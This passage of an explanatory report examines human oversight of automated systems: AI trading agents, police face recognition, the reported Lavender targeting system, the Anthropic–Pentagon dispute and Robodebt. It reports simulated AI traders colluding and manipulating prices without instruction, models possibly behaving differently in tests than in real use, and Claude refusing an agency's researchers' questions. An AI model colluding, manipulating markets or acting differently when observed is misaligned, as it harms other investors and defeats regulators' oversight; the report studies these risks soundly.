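The programs in that study only react to past results. Goldstein also describes a follow-up, again with Dou and Ji, in which the programs can to some extent anticipate events and plan for them. The market in the follow-up includes momentum traders, who buy when prices are rising. When the asset's true value went up, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above it, then sold as the price came back down, profiting from the momentum traders. The simpler programs did not do this. Again, the programs did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to manipulate anything.

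This is probably the more worrying result for regulators. Collusion makes a market somewhat worse for everyone else, while this kind of manipulation makes prices swing further than the news justifies. The result also suggests that the problem may grow as the programs become more capable, although one simulated market with a ready supply of momentum traders is weak evidence for a general trend.

### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

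Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". He counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the paper's 44 pages.

He has a point about ordinary usage, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. This definition fits the low-noise case well, since the programs punish deviations and the extra profit disappears when they can't. It is a poor fit for the high-noise case, where two programs that have separately learned to trade too timidly look more like two traders making the same mistake than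 like a cartel.

Other investors still lose money, whether or not the programs' conduct is called collusion. Goldstein is concerned that regulators have traditionally acted against collusion only on evidence of communication or intent, because they assumed people could hardly sustain it otherwise. If programs can sustain it without either, an investigator who searches for messages between firms will find none. If Brown is right that the conduct isn't collusion, this gap in enforcement is larger, because laws against collusion would be even harder to apply.

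These results come from simulations, but Goldstein is confident that they are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, he argues, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two".

 

That is true of a table of numbers, which contains no information about where it is running. But a program that behaves the same way in the same surroundings may behave differently in a real market, because the surroundings differ. Dou and colleagues are more careful than Goldstein on this, and describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. They also note that trading firms' algorithms may not rely on Q-learning alone.

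The biggest obstacle is time, because the simulated programs needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle down. If one period lasted a second, 20 million periods would take over three years of US trading days and 50 billion would take more than 8,000 years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but then the programs would learn to deal with simulated rivals. The claim is weaker still for LLMs, since some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026).

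Market data cannot settle the question yet because, as Goldstein acknowledges, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. The closest real-world evidence Dou and colleagues cite is a study that linked pricing algorithms to higher prices at German petrol stations. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, which is enough reason to look for it, but they don't show how common it is.

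### A run on a fund

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. The same kind of learned caution that made the speculators richer made these investors poorer and could cause a run on the fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must choose whether to redeem now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because they are hard to sell quickly, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

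2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how healthy the fund's investments are. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. The break-even point is 20 redemptions. So it makes sense to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. Below θ = 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is.

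Q-learning investors handled the basic game well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The researchers then added the risk of default, so that staying paid out at the full rate with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, but the Q-learners redeemed far more often, even at values of θ where staying was clearly better.

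The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either. Each round of the game stands alone, so the update rule loses its term for the future. When the fund defaults, π is zero, and with the paper's α of 0.1 the rule becomes

new Q(stay) = 0.9 × old Q(stay).

At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row cut the program's estimate of that value from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but the investors play 500,000 rounds. The program then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it rarely finds out that its estimate was wrong.

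This mechanism produces the speculators' "artificial stupidity". Whether it helps or hurts the programs' owners depends on the game. The size of the bad outcome matters a lot. When the researchers made a default pay 0.75 instead of nothing, while keeping the average the same, the Q-learners stopped redeeming in cases where staying was clearly best.

At θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay, as they should, but later drifted towards redeeming, sooner with a high learning rate than with a low one. Someone testing such a program before using it would miss this change if the test ended too early.

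### What the LLM investors wrote

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with DeepSeek's R1 model, using a separate copy for each investor. These investors compared average payoffs, and default risk had almost no effect on their choices. They all made the same choice when θ was very low or very high. At values in between, some redeemed and some stayed, although all had the same instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero.

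R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers used a second LLM to sort these texts by what each investor assumed about the others. Some investors assumed that everybody would stay because that was best for all, and they stayed. Others assumed that everybody would play safe, or that each of the others was equally likely to stay or redeem, and they redeemed. Anand and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was sound in each case, but that the investors had no shared expectation to coordinate on.

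The investors' decisions followed the theory closely once each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of its exact value. In every text, the investor now assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming when the instructions left out the fund and the money and offered only "Action A" and "Action B". The researchers suspect that financial language brings out a caution that the model acquired in training.

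How much the texts explain depends partly on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, which a later section discusses. The texts included calculations of how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, and these figures matched the correct ones almost exactly, which is fairly solid evidence that the investors had at least worked out the payoffs. It is harder to verify that an investor's stated assumption about the others caused its decision. Even if every text is accurate, an overseer could not have predicted from one investor's reasoning what the next copy of the same model would do. The study used a single model, so other LLMs may agree with each other either more or less.

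### How far firms have gone

Trading firms do not seem to have handed much over to such systems yet. In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her source is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body. The review calls the landscape "relatively nascent". According to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026), it concludes that firms have embedded AI in their processes but do not yet let it operate autonomously in the market. Practitioners from FMSB member firms wrote the review, so it is well informed, but it is also the industry's account of itself.

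One exception is a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, which Dou and colleagues say the SEC has approved. Its task is narrower than choosing what to trade, but it puts a learning program into a live market.

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms across finance in 2024. Three quarters already used AI, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, and most models did work of low importance. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, which may help explain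 the partial understanding.

These figures are old for a fast-moving subject. Berchem (2026) reports in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that a new survey was open to firms until 31 July 2026. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. These percentages aren't comparable with the older figures, which count uses rather than firms, and neither set is specifically about trading.

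Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster than the banks. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that in March the broker eToro began letting customers delegate trades to their own AI agents, in sub-accounts with fixed budgets. Robinhood followed with separate accounts for agents, and ThinkMarkets launched an agent that can place trades but cannot touch clients' funds. These are commercial products, so they provide little of the evidence a controlled trial would.

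The budget is a sensible control, much like the hard block that Citigroup's London desk lacked, but it protects only the individual customer. If thousands of agents run on the same model and sell on the same news, together they can push the price down even if each stays within its budget.

### Proposals for overseeing trading agents

Breeden thinks it is unlikely that firms can realistically rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and suggests they may need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements. She is surely right, if only because the programs trade too fast for a person to approve each order. The simulations also suggest that approval might not help even if there were time for it. A person asked to approve each of the colluding programs' orders would see a modest purchase of an underpriced asset and have no reason to refuse.

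She therefore considers safeguards for the whole market, such as a guardrail, similar to today's circuit breakers and kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues also favour safeguards that work whatever kind of AI is trading. A market-wide guardrail could interrupt a wave of selling, and the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a short interruption can help. It would do nothing about collusion, which causes no sudden move in prices. It might also be hard to tell which model was faulty, since the LLM investors' decisions were individually defensible but together produced an unpredictable result.

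Breeden's second idea is to build public-policy goals into the agents' own objectives. In Q-learning, the reward would become something like profit minus a penalty for harming the market. This would address the cause of the collusion, because the programs colluded in pursuit of the reward they were given. But harm to the market is hard to measure. Wiener's bottle factory is a warning about machines that pursue a measurable target, and a program might well find trades that harm the market without triggering the penalty. A firm that built the penalty into its agent could also lose business to firms that did not. Breeden suggests exploring the idea but does not propose a formula.

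Her third suggestion is to simulate the agents before they matter. *Project Logos* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, together with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project will have LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way when the BIS last updated its description in June 2026, and the description gives no results. The project's findings, like Goldstein's, may not apply to real markets, especially if the models can tell they are being tested.

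Anand and colleagues propose, more modestly, that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how firms train them. This seems the most useful first step. The data would let researchers check the simulations against real trading, which they can't do now, and collecting it requires no agreement on what the simulations prove.

Regulators are moving towards new rules but have written few so far. The FCA plans to adapt its framework after a review of AI in finance, according to CIO Dive. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the risks and asks whether supervisors need further powers in case interactions between models disrupt the market. Existing powers mostly concern what a particular firm or trader has done, but in the simulations the harm came from programs that were each doing what their owners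 wanted.

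## Surveillance: face recognition by police and target scoring in war

Trading programs act too quickly for anyone to approve each order, but a police officer usually has time to check a possible face match. In face recognition, and in the target scoring that journalists have reported from Gaza, a machine flags a person and a human decides whether to stop, arrest or kill them. How much protection this human in the loop provides depends on the catch rate, here meaning the share of wrongly flagged people whom the human rejects.

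### How a face becomes a match

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and lines it up so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. During training, the developer adjusts the network until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't measure simple features such as the width of a nose, so an officer can see the similarity score for two matched faces but not the reason for it.

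One common measure of similarity between two templates a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

To get the top part of the formula, the software multiplies the numbers in each position and adds up the results. The bottom part corrects for the lengths of the templates. In a simplified example with templates of three numbers, each template of length 1, the similarity between (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and between (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) it is 0.48. The software reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. At 0.64, the threshold used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), the first pair would match and the second would not, although the Met's supplier, NEC, may calculate its scores differently. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people, so somebody has to decide how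 much of one error to accept to avoid the other.

In live face recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes an operation in Victoria, central London, where alerts went to an officer in a control van and officers on the street then approached the person flagged. The watchlist covered about 17,000 people, and most of its images were custody photos.

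In retrospective face recognition, an investigator has one image, often a still from a security camera, and searches a database that may hold millions of photos. The software typically returns a ranked list of the most similar faces. It can return a list even if the culprit isn't in the database, and the larger the database, the more likely it is to contain a close lookalike. Image quality is also a problem. According to The Straits Times, CCTV pictures are not accurate enough for the live watchlist, but retrospective searches commonly start with them.

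Mistakes are usually easier to correct with live face recognition, because the person is present and can show identification. After a retrospective search, a wrong name can stay in the paperwork for months before any officer meets the person it belongs to.

### A few wanted people in a large crowd

Even accurate software can produce mostly wrong alerts if hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted. Let n be the number of people scanned, w the number of them on the watchlist, h the share of those whom the software recognizes, and f the chance that it wrongly matches anyone else. Then

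share of alerts that are wrong = f(n − w) ÷ [f(n − w) + hw].

Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software recognizes 90% of those, or 18.

| False-match rate f | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 18 | 5% |

A supplier could truthfully call the software in the first row 99.9% accurate on people who aren't wanted, but an officer who acted on every alert would stop the wrong person five times out of six.

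In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and called the figures laughable. One false alert in more than 330,000 faces is a very low rate, but there were no correct alerts, either because nobody on the watchlist came past or because the software missed them.

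### The Met's figures

The Met finds far more wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. Together, they scanned about 4.65 million faces and led to 2,878 alerts and roughly 1,500 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, which is 0.6% of alerts and about one for every 270,000 faces. Roughly 50 more are listed as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong, the share of false alerts would be about 2.3%. The previous year was similar, with 10 false alerts out of 2,077 in the 12 months to September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*).

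These are good results, and an officer in London who takes a live alert seriously is not trusting the system too much. But the Met has no record of the times the software fails to recognize a wanted person, so we can't calculate the hit rate h from its figures.

Police defend the technology mainly by pointing to arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads this work for the Met and nationally, told The Straits Times about a convicted paedophile whom the cameras identified as he walked holding an eight-year-old girl's hand. He is now back in prison. Officers on an ordinary patrol would probably not have found him.

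Claims about crime rates are weaker. The Met ran fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests, one false alert in 470,000 faces, and 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The arrests are real, but crime can fall for many reasons, and a comparison with the year before doesn't show whether the cameras caused the drop.

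Critics also object that face recognition treats every passer-by as a potential suspect, however accurate it becomes. In 2024 the Met detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime worker, after the system misidentified him. He and Big Brother Watch challenged its use in court on privacy grounds, but the High Court ruled for the police in April 2026.

### Differences between groups

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as calling the sample very small and any imbalance "not statistically significant". Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. If 30% of them were Black and the software was equally likely to misidentify people of any race, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving Black people would be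 less than 1 in 500. If half were Black, it would be about 1 in 18. Black people make up around 13.5% of London's population, but the share is much higher in some of the places where the Met often uses the cameras.

The pattern could also arise without any fault in the software. A false alert happens when someone resembles a person on the watchlist, and people tend to look more like others of their own sex and ethnic background. If Black men are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black men in the crowd are more likely to be falsely matched.

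Laboratory tests can control for this. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's NEC software with a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognized 89% of the people it should have and wrongly matched about 1 in 6,000 of the others. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold, but Black people got more false matches at lower ones. Critics reasonably dispute the Met's use of this study as proof that the system is unbiased, since a test that produces few errors can't show much about how they are distributed between groups.

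The older software behind the Police National Database, which British forces use for retrospective searches, did much worse. In NPL results that the Home Office published in December 2025, it wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of searches with white faces, 4.0% with Asian faces and 5.5% with Black faces at one setting. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, but reversed the change when forces complained of losing leads, because the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Citigroup's staff similarly loosened a limit that got in the way of their work but, unlike them, the police chiefs knew who would bear the errors.

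According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government plans to offer police forces a newer algorithm from the supplier Idemia in 2027. NPL tested the algorithm in December 2025, and the government describes it as highly accurate and free of bias. Until forces have it, people have to catch more of the errors made by the current software.

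### What people do with a suggested match

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people check the matches that face recognition software suggests. They used a system that checks Australian passport applications for identity fraud. Participants saw one face and the eight most similar faces the software had found in a large database of passport photos, and had to decide which, if any, showed the same person. Students got more than half of the decisions wrong for adults and more than 60% wrong for children, either by missing the right face or by choosing a wrong one.

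Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than the students. Specially trained facial examiners beat both by 20 percentage points. Practice alone evidently doesn't teach people to match unfamiliar faces, perhaps because a passport officer who accepts the wrong person seldom finds out.

The task is hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different, so the wrong faces left on the list are the ones most likely to fool a person too. This keeps d, the catch rate, low.

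Seeing a computer's decision can also change how people compare faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw no prior decision, while others saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The label shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the label attributed the decision to a person or a computer, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers at this task.

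The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, so the labels had not made them look less carefully. The labels changed how much similarity they needed before calling two faces the same. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, so telling officers to look harder would probably not help much. Hiding the software's verdict until officers have made their own judgement might help, but that is difficult with a candidate list because the software has already picked every face on it.

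*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) tests whether people improve on the decisions of a face recognition system. Across five experiments, people did better with advice from a system that was over 90% accurate than they did alone, but worse than the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help.

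Removing the human would still be a mistake in policing, because investigators can make more useful checks than comparing two photos. They can check where the suspect was, how tall the suspect is and whether anything else connects the suspect with the crime. These checks catch errors because they use information the software didn't have, just as Citigroup's trader found the wrong order by looking at a separate risk system.

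Investigators in England and Wales did not always corroborate possible face recognition matches before acting on them, according to a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, summarized in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds of respondents to a Home Office survey could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. British forces run more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but the inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

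The data protection regulator was also more concerned about retrospective photo searches than about live scanning, although public argument in Britain has mostly been about street cameras. It made 29 recommendations after auditing the Met, and Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three urgent ones concerned retrospective searches.

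### The arrest of Robert Williams

In the first widely known wrongful arrest from face recognition in the United States, a bad match got past several human checks. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020, The New York Times) reported the case, and a lawsuit later added detail.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A contractor who handled the shop's security reviewed the surveillance video and sent a copy to the police. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a dim, grainy still from it to search the state's database. The software returned 243 photos. The ninth was an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb.

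The examiner chose Williams and sent Detroit police a report, which warned in capital letters that the result was an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to the security contractor, who picked him. She had not been in the shop during the theft, so she could only compare the photos with the video she had already watched. This is roughly the task that participants in White and colleagues' study found hard.

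The police now had a computer match and a witness, but both relied on the same poor image. The line-up was worse than no check at all, because it made a guess look like confirmation. A magistrate signed a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours.

During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and the detectives could see at once that he was not the man. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong. The error had gone unnoticed for ten months, until after Williams was arrested. Nobody had asked where he was on the day of the theft.

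Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review past cases back to 2017. The requirement for independent evidence is the most important change, because the detective in Williams's case had acted against a warning on the report.

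### Later arrests and new rules

Other forces have repeated the mistake since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. The New York Times reported that a face recognition search had returned six possible matches and that the victim then picked him from a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

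Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, in July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after face recognition linked her to images of the suspect. According to local press reports, bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she was released on Christmas Eve after more than five months in custody. In Britain, The Guardian reported that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a retrospective face recognition search.

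Checking their height, phone records or bank statements would have cleared these people before they were arrested. We don't know how common such cases are or what share of searches go wrong, because a wrongful arrest only becomes public if the person can prove the mistake and finds someone to listen. Chiswick has said that no false live alert has led to an arrest, and the known wrongful arrests come from searches with a single photo.

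The British government plans a law that would require police use of face recognition to be "intelligence-led and proportionate" and require independent tests for bias. A regulator could pause deployments. If the regulator looks only at the algorithms, it will miss the problem the inspectors found. It would also need to check case files to see what officers did between the match and the arrest.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under this rule, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

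A second reviewer helps more if the two people judge the match separately. Suppose each would accept a given wrong match 30% of the time. If they judged independently, both would accept it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second reviewer knows what the first decided and goes along with it, the figure stays near 30%. Howard and colleagues' result suggests that a colleague's verdict would sway a reviewer as much as a computer's. Even reviewers who never speak to each other are not fully independent, because a close lookalike will tend to fool both.

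The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match does the most harm in these fields. Two trained reviewers working separately would still be better than one untrained reviewer, but I expect Detroit's requirement for outside evidence to catch more errors.

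### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The army trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find features they shared, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. It then scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. As with face recognition, someone had to choose a threshold, and a lower one produced more targets. At its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people.

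About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of these targets by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The sources said the army then approved it for wide use and stopped requiring officers to examine the underlying data. One officer, who said he had "zero added-value as a human", described spending around 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

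If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The sources mentioned police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a phone that a militant once used. Most of those would be men, so checking the target's sex would catch almost none of the errors, and d was close to zero however carefully an officer did the check. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours.

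The 90% figure is less reliable than it looks. The staff who checked the sample could compare it only with intelligence, some of which may have come from the same surveillance. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful under international law and the army's own rules.

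No outside body has settled the matter. Six consistent accounts deserve weight, especially because the officers were describing their own conduct, but they can't establish how the whole army worked. The denial concerns the system's purpose and what the rules require, so it could be true even if analysts under pressure for more targets spent 20 seconds on an examination that the rules said should be independent. Knight Capital also had a compliance process, which did not prevent its trading losses.

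If the accounts are accurate, the army chose to work at that speed, since nothing about the machine prevented officers from taking longer over each name. In a laboratory study described in a later section, Horowitz and Kahn examined how people use AI advice in a military identification task, but no experiment reproduces the pressure on those officers. Unlike the detectives in Detroit, an officer who approved the wrong target would probably never meet the person and learn of the mistake.

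### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over who decides when a human must stay in the loop. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The military already relied on Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the model played a part in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

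Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that they can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's limit on surveillance concerned Americans. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it said a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

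Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should make the final decision. The Pentagon's argument has some force, because a government is accountable to voters and courts in a way that a company setting its terms of service is not. Anthropic's argument also has some force, because much surveillance that was impractical when people had to read everything may still be lawful. "All lawful uses" therefore covers more in practice than it did when legislators wrote the laws.

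Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. He used two laws, each of which lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

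The appeals court's reasons are more about control than about surveillance or weapons. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

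A commander who can't predict whether a system will work has a real oversight problem, whether or not the designation was justified. But the evidence that Claude posed this problem was fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

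Neither side's position would do much to prevent the kind of review that +972 described. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is still a human in the loop, so a ban on *fully* autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's assurance of human involvement would probably both allow such a review. A limit on domestic surveillance would not apply to scoring the population of a foreign territory.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive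 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in other accounts. The surviving designation remains in force while the court considers the request, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding.

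## Automated decisions on welfare benefits, and the legal duty of human review

A wrong face match does harm only when an officer acts on it, but a benefits agency can let a computer send out demands for money without an official's involvement, as Australia's did in a scheme now known as Robodebt. In a Dutch scandal of the same years, an official reviewed the files a computer selected but didn't know why it had selected them. European law gives people some right to human review of automated decisions, though there is much disagreement about how useful that review is.

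### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants report this themselves, while employers report pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two. If a claimant did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered. For a full year, that means

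assumed pay per fortnight = yearly pay ÷ 26.

The system raised a debt when the assumed pay was too high for the benefit the person had received. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) investigated the scheme and in its report called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview.

Suppose, under simplified rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no pay.

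| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Assumed pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on assumed pay | None claimed | $50 |
| False debt | None | $450 |

The system would demand 13 × $450 = $5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty would bring that to $6,435. She owes nothing.

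Averaging works only for people whose pay hardly changes. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, points out that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small.

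### The checks that the department removed

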